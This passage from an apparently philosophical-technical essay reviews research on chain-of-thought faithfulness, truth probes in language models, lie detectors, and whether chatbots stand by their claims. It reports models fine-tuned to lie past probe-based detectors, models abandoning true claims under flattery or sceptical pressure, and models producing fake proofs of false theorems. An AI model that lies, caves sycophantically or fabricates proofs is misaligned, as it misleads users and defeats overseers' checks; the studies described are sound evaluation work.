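Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this for eleven models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion weights. They interrupt a chain of thought after a chosen step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability the model gives to the answer it reaches after the full chain. They then slightly change the numbers in that step and measure again. They make both measurements twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also altered.

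Suppose a model is working out how many eggs are left when someone buys three boxes of twelve and breaks five. It has written "3 × 12 = 36" and "36 − 5 = 31", and the step under test is a check: "three dozen minus five is 31". With invented numbers, the measurements might look like this:

| Earlier steps | Probability of "31" with the check intact | Probability of "31" with the check altered | Difference |
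|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Altered | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The first row tests whether the model needs the check when everything else is correct, and the second tests whether the check can lead it to the right answer when the rest is wrong. The step's "True-Thinking Score" is the average of the two differences, ignoring minus signs, which here is 0.105. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the model's confidence by no more than half a percentage point on average.

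On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this measure. The figure was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, though not consistently. In a 7-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 tested on harder competition problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were the model's checks on its own work. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers, and the model wrote the wrong answer even though a correct check came immediately before it.

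Removing steps gave similar results. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps first. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened chains. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while the average chain shrank from 732 tokens to 488. They describe this as a reduction of 66%, but the reduction is one third.

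The study is good evidence that readers can't assume every written step contributed to the answer. But a low score can have other causes. If a question is easy enough for the model to answer immediately, no step will make much difference, and if two steps contain the same information, altering one will have little effect. The test also changes only numbers. Changing "hence 8 divides p" to "hence 9 divides p" would test whether the model uses the number, but would barely test whether it relies on the inference. Even in the worst of these models, at least 40% of the steps affected the answer, so the results don't support the idea that the whole chain of thought has no effect on the answer.

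The study also suggests that the difference between used and unused steps lies in the network itself. The researchers computed the average difference in the network's internal activity between high-scoring and low-scoring steps. Adding this difference to the activity on a step that the model was not using could make the model use it, and in some cases the model then followed its own check and corrected an earlier error. Subtracting the difference could make the model stop using a step that contained a mistake. So a model may write down a good check and be able to use it, yet reach its answer without using it.

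The theorems suggest that when a problem is easy enough for the layers to solve without help, the written steps may contribute nothing to the answer. If a problem needs more successive operations than the layers allow, a model that reliably solves it must be storing intermediate results in its text. Running totals seem to be an example, since DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do four additions without writing anything. This is also evidence against a simple version of Floridi and colleagues' view that "let's think step by step" works by triggering an imitation of how people set out their reasoning. The written steps may well begin as imitation, but they can also let the network solve problems it couldn't solve without them.

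### Retrieval or reasoning

Kambhampati attributes the success of reasoning models to what he calls "approximate retrieval". On this hypothesis, a model draws on the vast number of worked examples in its training data and assembles something that resembles them. He places this process between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. The written tokens work like mumbling to jog one's memory. They change the text the model is continuing so that a correct solution becomes more probable, and their literal meaning is incidental. He thinks that models mostly don't learn the algorithm for a task, and that the Apple puzzles showed how far their training lets them follow its steps. Newer models can follow the steps further.

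The hypothesis fits the swapped traces and the invalid steps that precede correct solutions. It also fits a study by Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, which found that reasoning models could do very well on visual analogy puzzles by using "surface-level shortcuts" instead of the intended rule. It doesn't explain the long additions as easily. No training text contains a particular sequence of 2,100 random words and their running total, so a model can't retrieve the whole solution. Kambhampati can reply that the model retrieves each small step and combines them. But a system that applies the right step to the current total 2,000 times in a row does most of what people expect of an algorithm, so he would then need to specify a result that the hypothesis rules out. He could predict, for example, that accuracy will fall sharply when a task keeps its logical form but looks unlike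 anything in the training text.

Bubeck holds the opposite view. When asked whether OpenAI's model had used outside software to solve its geometry problem, he said that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone could read the chain of thought. But according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI released only a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another of the company's models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their reasoning models' raw chains of thought private, so outside researchers can't run tests like those of Zhao and colleagues on the strongest systems, and a summary can't show which steps the model used. A correct solution is strong evidence against the performance claim regardless of how the model reached it, but it is weak evidence that the model reasons as people do.

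People's stated reasons don't always match how they actually think either. Kambhampati's group, quoted in TechTalks, observes that people are "unlikely to have direct and explicit access" to their own thought processes. Someone may decide quickly and find the reasons afterwards. Published proofs routinely leave out the false starts and the lucky guess that led to the theorem. If a mismatch between the stated steps and the real process showed that a system doesn't reason, it would also show that many people don't. A critic could still argue that the mismatch is larger or more frequent in models, but showing this would require running the same test on both, and it is harder to alter a number in a person's thoughts than in a model's written steps.

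The causes of an answer matter much less to the standing claim, that a model isn't committed to what it outputs. A mathematician who guesses a theorem and constructs a proof the next day has to answer for a gap in any line of the proof, even though none of those lines led her to the theorem. So a chain of thought that played no part in producing an answer doesn't prove that the model lacks commitments. A chain of thought that fully caused the answer wouldn't prove that the model has them either. The carried digits inside a pocket calculator also cause its answer, and nobody expects the calculator to defend them.

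## Whether the network represents what is true

A network might represent whether a statement is true even when the text it produces is false. Mácha thinks current networks can't do this because they don't represent propositions. Researchers can investigate this in models with public weights by examining the numbers a network computes as it processes a sentence.

### Building a truth probe

A truth probe is a simple classifier that tries to read from those numbers whether a statement is true. To build one, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, run each through the network and record its activity at one layer, usually at the last word or the full stop, where the network has access to the whole sentence. The recorded activity is a list of thousands of numbers, x. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

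p(true) = σ(θ·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The weights, θ, define a direction in the space of possible activity, and b is a constant. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used a simple θ, the average activity for true statements minus the average for false ones. They also shifted the activity so that its overall average was zero, which let them drop b. The table gives an invented example in which the activity is only two numbers. The true training statements average (2, 1) and the false ones (−2, −1), so θ = (4, 2).

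| Statement | Activity x | θ·x | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: "Paris is in France" | (3, 1) | 14 | over 0.99 |
| Training: "Tokyo is in Japan" | (1, 1) | 6 | over 0.99 |
| Training: "Paris is in Japan" | (−1, −2) | −8 | under 0.01 |
| Training: "Tokyo is in France" | (−3, 0) | −12 | under 0.01 |
| New: "Lima is in Peru" | (0.5, 0.2) | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| New: "Lima is in Norway" | (−0.5, 0.1) | −1.8 | 0.14 |

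A harder test is whether a probe works on a topic it wasn't trained on. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on Meta's LLaMA-2 models using only comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the models with 13 billion and 70 billion weights, these probes correctly classified more than 95% of statements about what Spanish words mean as true or false.

This shows that the activity carries information about truth, but the network might not use that information. To test whether it does, Marks and Tegmark gave the models a short list of statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by one without a label. They added θ to the activity on the unlabelled statement and measured how much this changed the model's probabilities for the two labels. In the example above, adding (4, 2) moves the average activity for false statements, (−2, −1), to the average for true ones. If the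 probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and adding θ raises the average for false ones to 0.59, it has closed 1.19 of the 1.4 gap, or 85%.

In the 13-billion-weight model, pushing false statements along the direction found from statements about cities and their negations covered 85% of the gap, and pushing true statements the opposite way covered 97%. When the researchers fitted θ by logistic regression, a standard statistical method, the figures were only 33% and 52%, although the two kinds of probe classified the statements about equally well. A probe may therefore classify statements accurately using a direction that has little effect on what the network does.

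### Negation and other confusions

A probe may also pick up something that merely accompanies truth in its training data. One source of error is the labels, because people supply them and people make mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore designed a method that needs no labels. For a question such as whether cats are mammals, it records the activity for the answer "yes" and for the answer "no". It then looks for a direction that gives the two answers probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ for which this quantity is small:

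(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first squared term penalises a probe that rates both answers true or both false. The second penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a penalty of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, against 67.2% for the models' own answers. When the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions in the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy didn't fall.

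Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that the word "not" caused both kinds of probe to fail. Their labelled probes, trained on Meta's LLaMA-30B, classified about 82% of scientific statements correctly without having seen that topic in training, but only about 40% of negated scientific statements, which is worse than chance. Even with other negated statements in the training data, accuracy reached at most 60%. The method of Burns and colleagues scored between 50% and 57% on pairs made up of a statement and its negation, and in most cases it had only learned which of the two contained "not".

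Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that logical consistency can't single out truth. Suppose a direction tracks whether most people believe a statement. If most people believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, they don't believe that it isn't, so this direction would satisfy the formula about as well as one that tracked truth.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe might do worse than chance because a network may represent how closely two things are associated, as Beijing and China are. Close association is a sign of truth in "Beijing is in China" but of falsehood in "Beijing is not in China", so a probe that detects association gets negations backwards. Training probes on statements together with their negations makes association useless as a clue, and this improved the probes. Model size also mattered, since the directions separating true from false statements were opposite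 for "larger than" and "smaller than" in the 13-billion-weight model but the same in the 70-billion-weight one.

They also checked whether the probes were only measuring how probable a text is, since one might expect a network trained on prediction to represent that. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives France the highest probability of any country, so the more probable statement is false. On sets of statements like this, where the probable ones tended to be false, probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements. This is good evidence that the networks represent more than plausibility. The interventions were less clear-cut, since pushing false statements along a direction for likely text still covered 70% of the gap in the smaller model. And because all the curated statements were simple and uncontroversial, the experiments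 can't show whether the networks represent what is true or what is commonly believed.

### Lies, personas and newer models

More recent studies test probes mainly as lie detectors, and their results are mixed. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried four detectors, two of which were probes of internal activity, on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion weights. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, which fits Marks and Tegmark's finding about size.

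Cooney then trained 13 reasoning models to state the opposite of what their chains of thought showed they believed. Every detector that relied on internal activity or output probabilities became much less accurate. A detector that read the chain of thought was still right 82% of the time, averaged over lies and truthful statements. This was partly because Cooney had also used the chains of thought to check what the models believed. The training might have changed how these models represent truth, or the probes might have missed a representation that was still there. Either way, as Cooney concludes, current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

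Role-play causes a similar problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models told to play characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight earlier probes on these answers, and many failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. A probe that works only when the instructions differ may be detecting the instructions. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) attribute such problems to flawed assumptions behind existing probes and propose a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes.

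These studies make it hard to argue that networks have a single direction for truth that any probe can read in any situation. Networks may still carry information about truth, since probes do transfer between topics and activity along some directions affects the output.

### How prediction could produce a truth direction

If pretraining rewards only matching text, it isn't obvious why a network should represent truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to occur alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A network that represents the first statement as false can therefore predict the next one better.

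The cross-entropy loss makes it possible to calculate the gain. Suppose each text makes two claims, and each claim has a very large number of possible answers. In 80% of texts both answers are correct, and in the other 20% both are random. A network that has memorised the facts but ignores whether the first claim is correct should give the correct second answer a probability of about 0.8 and spread the other 0.2 evenly. A network that checks the first claim can give the correct second answer a probability close to 1 in reliable texts, and spread its probability evenly in the others. Checking lowers the average loss on the second answer by

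−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50 nats.

The gain is greatest, at 0.69 nats, when half the texts are reliable, and disappears when all of them are.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on artificial texts of this kind, 99% of them reliable. Within 1,000 training batches it had memorised the facts, but it predicted the correct second answer with near certainty even in unreliable texts. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly separate true first claims from false ones, and at about the same time the network's predictions became less confident after false claims.

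The researchers also worked out how the network did this. It compares the answer it has memorised with the one in the text. If the text gives Paris as the capital of France, the two largely cancel out, but if it gives Rome, a large remainder is left. The network then rescales all its activity to a standard size, so a small remainder makes the rest of the signal stronger and the next prediction more confident.

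The training claim correctly describes what the loss rewards, but this experiment undermines the common inference that a model trained this way cannot track truth. Murray Shanahan wrote that the mechanisms of a bare language model "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the words it predicts. Levinstein and Herrmann quoted this passage and replied that tracking truth might help a model predict tokens. The one-layer network is an example of this, and it was trained only on next-token prediction.

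However, "truth" in this experiment means the answer that the training texts give most often. If 70% of the texts said that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the network would treat that error as true. The training texts also had to include falsehoods, because the fully trained network never developed the truth direction when every text was reliable.

The evidence that real text has the required pattern is weak. In 2,913 annotated news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that events labelled as certainly false occurred together about twice as often as expected by chance. But under this kind of labelling scheme, an event counts as false if the article presents it as not having happened, even when the article is truthfully reporting that, say, a strike did not take place. The finding is therefore poor evidence that false claims cluster.

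A test on Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model from Meta, supports the hypothesis better. After two false sentences about which languages people speak, the model assigned the correct answer in the next sentence about a quarter of the probability it assigned after two true sentences. The hypothesis predicts this behaviour, though the researchers doubt that a full-size model uses the same mechanism as their small one.

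### Implanted facts and missing propositions

Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions for a pattern of activity to represent truth. It must carry information about truth, the network must use it, and it must be able to be wrong. Researchers use probes to test whether the pattern carries the information and interventions to test whether the network uses it. They can test whether the pattern can be wrong by giving a model a false fact and checking whether the network then treats that fact like the truths it already has.

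In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and co-authors tested whether false facts implanted in a language model behave like real knowledge. If the implanted fact were that a marathon is 60 kilometres long, for example, they would ask whether the model uses it in loosely related estimates, such as how much water a runner needs, and whether it keeps to the fact when challenged. They also used linear probes to compare the model's internal activity for implanted facts with that for genuine knowledge. Stating the fact in the prompt, or directly editing the weights thought to store it, failed to implant it deeply. Further training on many artificial documents consistent with the fact often succeeded, and the implanted fact then behaved much like real knowledge. However, facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were fragile, and the probes could distinguish them from real knowledge.

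These results are evidence both for and against the idea that truth constrains a network. If an implanted fact spreads to distant questions, the network has done more than memorise a sentence. If some falsehoods are hard to implant, the network must be sensitive to how they fit with the rest of what it has learned. But training on documents alone could implant many other falsehoods. The network learns about marathons only from text, so if enough of that text states the same falsehood, the network's internal sign of truth can attach to it.

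Mácha argues that a model lacks a reliable source of truths and, more basically, that it could not represent truths properly even if it had one. By his standard, a proposition must be a discrete unit with a truth value, engineers must be able to find and change it separately, and the system's training or design must link it to something checkable. Current networks probably don't meet this standard. Mácha cites an experiment by Nicola De Cao and co-authors in which correcting a model's answer about the capital of Namibia made it less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. This wouldn't happen in a system that stored each fact separately.

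But Mácha also needs to show that truth can't constrain the output without such units, and Marks and Tegmark's interventions are evidence against that, because they changed a model's verdicts by altering a pattern spread over many numbers. Mácha accepts that researchers have found directions associated with truth and that networks represent propositions in a distributed form, so he can still claim only that this form is unreliable. That could reasonably explain some invented facts, but it is a much weaker claim than saying models have no propositions. Nobody can locate and edit a single belief in a human brain either. He also attributes the representation of facts in a network's middle layers to training after pretraining, but Ravfogel and colleagues obtained a truth direction from next-token prediction alone.

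Mácha's proposed remedy, which he calls speculative, is to give each atomic proposition its own vector. Atomic propositions are those whose truth doesn't depend on one another. This might suit a list of capital cities, but mathematical statements depend on one another. Whether 91 is prime depends on whether 7 divides it, and a proof sets out these dependences. Mácha leaves such dependences to a higher level of the system, so a model built his way would still need some other means of reasoning.

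### Truth that doesn't govern the output

Even when researchers can read from a network what it is about to answer, they may not be reading anything about truth. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, studied how early an answer becomes fixed. ("Commit" here means only that the model's preference has settled, not that it has taken on an obligation.) They asked Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write several lines before its verdict. At every token they computed

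δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no),

using the probabilities the model would give to each verdict if it had to answer at that point. They counted the answer as fixed once the model favoured its eventual verdict with at least 88% confidence and never switched before writing it.

On average, the answer was fixed 17 to 31 tokens before it appeared. When comparing two sums, the model got about 16% of the questions wrong, and in eight of these cases its preference for the wrong answer had also settled early, an average of 19 tokens before it appeared. The quantity δ therefore tracks what the model will output, whether or not it is correct. Artificially shifting the internal activity changed δ but didn't reliably change the verdict. These were easy questions for one small model, so the figures don't show how early answers settle in long proofs, but they add to the evidence from Zhao and colleagues that some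 written steps come too late to affect the answer.

Even a perfect truth probe could miss errors in proofs. The faulty proof about √8 has a true conclusion, so the probe would accept that conclusion. The error is in an inference, and finding it requires a representation of which statements follow from which. The experiments on cities, languages and Spanish words don't test for such a representation. A truth probe can also miss deception that involves no false statements. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models could reliably mislead people this way.

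A network may also represent a statement as false and produce it anyway. When Ravfogel and colleagues pushed Llama-3-8B's activity towards "true", the correct answer tended to become more probable, even after a series of false sentences. The false context had lowered that answer's probability, although the model had the information to make it higher.

Later training can separate what a model represents from what it outputs in a similar way. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic fine-tuned models to lie and then asked them whether their own statements were truthful. The models could usually identify the lies they had told. Given one lie and one truthful statement, their judgements would on average pick out the lie about 82% of the time.

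## Whether models stand by what they say

Researchers can test from a language model's outputs alone whether it responds as a committed speaker would be expected to. Such a speaker should accept what follows from their claims and avoid contradicting themselves. They should also keep to a claim when someone merely questions it, but give it up and admit they were wrong when someone offers a good reason against it.

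In an invented exchange, a user asks a chatbot whether 8 must divide p whenever 8 divides p². The chatbot says no, because 8 divides 4² but not 4. The user asks whether a proof that relies on this step has a gap, and the chatbot says it does. The user then writes, "Are you sure? I think 8 has to divide p." The chatbot apologises and agrees. When the user points out that 8 divides 16 but not 4, it agrees that the step fails. Finally, the user asks whether it made a mistake. It replies that 4 is a counterexample, as it explained at the start, and doesn't mention that it had later agreed that 8 must divide p.

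| What a committed speaker should do | What the chatbot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accept consequences | Agreed that the proof has a gap | Pass |
| Hold firm against a bare challenge | Gave up a correct answer because the user doubted it | Fail |
| Avoid contradiction | Accepted the rule without dealing with its own counterexample | Fail |
| Give way to a good reason | Dropped the rule when the user gave the counterexample | Pass |
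| Own a withdrawal | Passed over the answer it had to take back | Fail |

Giving way to the counterexample shows little on its own, because a system that agreed with every message would do the same. Tests of firmness alone have a similar problem, since a system that never changed an answer would pass them all. A good test therefore needs both challenges that give no reason and challenges that give a real one. Belief-R, a 2024 test by Wilie and co-authors, measures whether models revise their conclusions when new evidence calls for it. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) reports that even large models performed near chance on it, sometimes changing their answers too readily and sometimes keeping answers they should have changed.

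Failing such tests doesn't prove the standing claim, because a person who behaved like this chatbot would still be bound by their answers. The results matter more to functionalists, who define commitment largely by such behaviour.

### Whose commitments they would be

In "Role play with large language models" (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds compare a chatbot to an actor improvising a part. A base model can continue text by any kind of speaker. It will continue an astronomer's lecture with astronomy and a flat-earther's blog with arguments that the Earth is flat. The model doesn't contradict itself by doing both, just as a novelist doesn't by writing two characters who disagree.

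They illustrate the account with the game of twenty questions. A human player who says "I've thought of something" has chosen an object and must answer every question about that object. A chatbot may output the same words without having settled on anything. If it reveals at the end that the object was a pencil, the user can make it generate that last reply again, and this time it may reveal a key, which fits the earlier answers just as well. (A reasoning model could avoid this by writing down the object in its chain of thought, provided that the system keeps that text for later turns.)

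Fine-tuning narrows the range of characters a model plays until its most probable reply to a user, by far, is that of a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. The model can still play other characters, for example when a user asks it to be a conspiracy theorist. But in ordinary conversations, the assistant is the obvious candidate for the speaker whose commitments are in question, and one can ask how stable that character is.

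Some of what looks like instability may be part of the character a model is trained to play. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and co-authors documented that models trained on human ratings tend to agree with whatever position a user expresses, probably because raters preferred agreeable answers. This tendency is known as sycophancy. A model that drops a correct answer when the user objects may therefore be consistently playing a character who tries to please. Later benchmarks, including SYCON-Bench and TRUTH DECAY (both 2025), measure sycophancy over several turns of conversation.

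### Talking models out of the obvious

Sokol and colleagues tried to make models abandon five claims that nobody reasonably disputes: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that the Apollo landings happened, that evolution is true, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Without ever giving evidence against the claims, they appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a system trained on data it can't check has no right to be sure of anything, used the model's earlier concessions against it, and accused it of evasive tactics.

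They first tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eight gave way, typically within three to eight turns, and appeals to the relationship with the user were enough to bring this about. When a user asked DeepSeek Reasoner to "take a risk with me" instead of hiding behind its training data, it agreed and wrote that the Earth is flat. GPT-4o went further and described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp.

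In February 2026 the researchers tested eight successors, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Some of these resisted the appeals to friendship even when the user threatened to end the conversation, and explained what was wrong with the user's demand. But they were vulnerable to the sceptical arguments. They conceded that their confidence only reflected their training data, applied that concession to the claim in question, and then gave up the claim. The newer models do better on this test than their predecessors but don't pass it, since each gave way somewhere.

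The test is very strict, however. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a single lapse in any run as a failure. They also counted suspending judgement as giving way, and when a newer model resisted one tactic, they tried another. They don't report how often the models failed. They also describe the procedure inconsistently. In one passage, each conversation stops at the first lapse, while in another it continues for 20 turns regardless. The study therefore shows that lapses occur, but not that they are common.

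People didn't take the test, and they might not pass it either. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants had to say which of several lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had unanimously given an obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about a third of the time, and about three in four did so at least once, so most would have failed a test that counts a single lapse as failure. As for the sceptical arguments, René Descartes asked in his *Meditations* whether a deceiver might make him go wrong every time he added two and three. A student who suspended judgement about arithmetic during a seminar on Descartes would be following the argument, and would presumably still rely on arithmetic afterwards.

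Sokol and colleagues conclude that the five claims don't work as core beliefs for these models. A thinker keeps a core belief even without an answer to an objection, because so much else depends on it. The researchers observe that the models kept a claim only as long as they could answer the objections to it. On Brandom's account of commitment, giving up a claim one can't defend may be what a speaker ought to do, but only if the objection is a good one. The objection that training data might be wrong applies to every claim a model could make, including the user's own claim. It therefore gives no reason to prefer a flat Earth to a round one, and a speaker who is sensitive to reasons should notice this.

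GPT-4o's description of the flat Earth also reads more like a story than a change of mind, which fits the role-play account. The researchers told the models not to treat the claim as a hypothesis and excluded replies that openly did so, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out that some of the remaining replies were also pretence.

### Would a stable character be enough?

Even if developers trained a character to keep to its claims under any pressure that came without evidence or argument, philosophers would still disagree about whether it was committed to them. Sherlock Holmes is a stable character, but nobody can hold him to his deductions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds hold that there is no authentic voice beneath the roles a model plays, so a perfectly stable assistant would still be a role. Mallory holds that users play a game of make-believe with chatbots, which would mean that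 the assistant's commitments existed only within the game.

But a chatbot's character, unlike Holmes, can respond to a new objection. The comparison with acting is also imperfect, because an actress can disown her lines once she leaves the stage, whereas a chatbot never speaks outside a role. This could mean that nobody is there to be committed, or that the distinction between the role and the speaker no longer matters. Sokol and colleagues lean towards the latter view when they write that a commitment from later training could in principle be as central to a system as one from pretraining. They would check whether the commitment also stays firm under kinds of pressure that the developers didn't train the system to resist.

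A stable character won't be enough for critics who also require a speaker to have something at stake. It would remove one of their objections, though, because there would be a single speaker whose claims others could track.

### Proofs of false theorems

Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because a false statement has no proof. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) asked ten models to prove 504 false statements. They took problems from 2025 competitions, used GPT-5-mini to make each one false but plausible, and had an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist check the results. One original problem, for example, was to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that it has none. A model failed if it missed the error and produced a supposed proof. Another model classified the answers, and its labels matched human labels 95% of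 the time.

GPT-5 did best but still "proved" 29.0% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70.2%. Models that solved more of the original problems tended to accept fewer of the false ones, though DeepSeek-V3.1 was an exception.

These failures could come from deference to the user or from inability to see the error. A comparison by Petrov and colleagues, limited to problems that required proofs, helps to separate the two. GPT-5 "proved" 47.7% of the false statements when it had failed to solve the original problem and 21.5% when it had solved it. Lack of ability therefore explains some of the failures, but in about a fifth of the cases where GPT-5 could prove the original theorem, it also "proved" an incompatible altered version in a separate conversation.

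In another experiment, Petrov and colleagues edited the conversation so that the model itself seemed to have proposed the false theorem. Failure rates rose further, by up to 15.6 percentage points. Telling the models to check the statement before proving it helped, lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34.1 points. This suggests that many of the failures occurred because the models assumed the statement was true. Students make the same assumption when an exam question begins "Prove that", but the study didn't test any students.

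A successor called BrokenArXiv uses false versions of results from research papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, reports tests of models on 87 such statements from February to April 2026. A model passes if its response identifies the statement as false or states that the model can't prove it. The table also gives each model's score on true theorems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

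| Model | False statements it didn't claim to prove | Olympiad score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.2% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.2% | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 47.0% |

GPT-5.5 did almost twice as well as GPT-5.4 on the false statements, although their Olympiad scores were nearly the same. So a model can become much better at refusing false theorems without becoming much better at proving true ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest score of the five, yet it was among the models that resisted Sokol and colleagues' appeals to friendship. Evidently, a model that holds firm about the shape of the Earth won't necessarily do so about unfamiliar mathematics. The published comparison stops at GPT-5.5, which dates from April 2026.

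Both benchmarks contain only false statements, so a model could score perfectly by rejecting everything. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a small model, with 8 billion weights, to label mathematical statements true or false, using 3,026 pairs of a true statement and an altered version of it. On BrokenArXiv statements from April 2026, the share the model identified as false rose from 40% to 87% after training. But on a set of 200 true and 200 false statements, the share of true statements it rejected also rose, from 38.5% to 51.5%.

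The model rejected about 79% of the false statements in the balanced set, so it had learned something about the difference between true and false statements. But if a mathematician gave it 100 statements, ten of them false, it would reject about eight of the false ones and 46 of the true ones, so most of its rejections would be wrong. It also gave both statements in a pair the same verdict 59% of the time, which a speaker who understood what each statement rules out would rarely do.

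### Knowing what an assertion requires

A model could also know the rules of assertion without following them. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could be true, since people often fail to notice rain. It is absurd to assert because someone who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it.

The sceptical messages in Sokol and colleagues' study rely on a similar tension. The user gets the model to admit that it doesn't know the Earth is round, then complains that it still relies on the claim. "The Earth is round, but I don't know that it is" sounds almost as odd as Moore's sentence. A speaker can remove the oddness by taking back either half, and the models that gave way took back the true claim that the Earth is round.

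Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models recognise Moore's paradox. They asked 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, whether sentences attributed to a speaker called Robin made sense. Each of 200 statements appeared as an ordinary sentence ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay"), a Moore sentence ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that") and a contradiction ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't"). All the models except Haiku with reasoning switched on ranked the sentences as people do in the same task, accepting the ordinary sentence most often, the Moore sentence less often and the contradiction least often.

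Rewording Moore's sentence barely changed how often the models accepted it, but changing the situation had a large effect, so they hadn't just memorised that a particular string of words is bad. When Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding a comment, the models accepted the sentence more often, by 53 percentage points on average with reasoning and 40 without. They were right to, because someone reading aloud doesn't vouch for the words.

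Zheng and colleagues then tested whether these judgements come from reasoning about what a speaker would do. They described 12 situations and asked each model how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each. Separately, they told the model what Robin had said and asked which situation she was probably in. The two sets of answers often conflicted. In one kind of situation, Robin has good evidence that, say, a glass walkway is safe, but doesn't believe it. Most models rated her as likely to say that the walkway isn't safe and ruled out "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet when told that she had said exactly this, they rated the same situation as a likely explanation.

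Switching on reasoning made such conflicts more frequent. Models often named Moore in their written reasoning, some of them in more than 89% of cases, which suggests that they were recalling a rule about the paradox. The researchers conclude that models have learned it as "a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". This goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Written reasoning doesn't necessarily show how a model reached its verdict, and nobody gave the second test to people, whose answers might conflict too. All the questions also concern Robin, and a model could judge her perfectly while violating the same norm in its own outputs, or misjudge her while following it.

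### Telling belief from fact

Holding others to their commitments requires keeping track of what they have claimed, even when it is false. Mirac Suzgun and co-authors (2025) tested this with questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always "yes", but models answered "no" more often when X was false. The paper's title, "Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact", presents this as a general failing.

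Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the test on ten models with public weights, using 1,000 statements and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when the statement was true than when it was false. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models did 14 points better on false statements.

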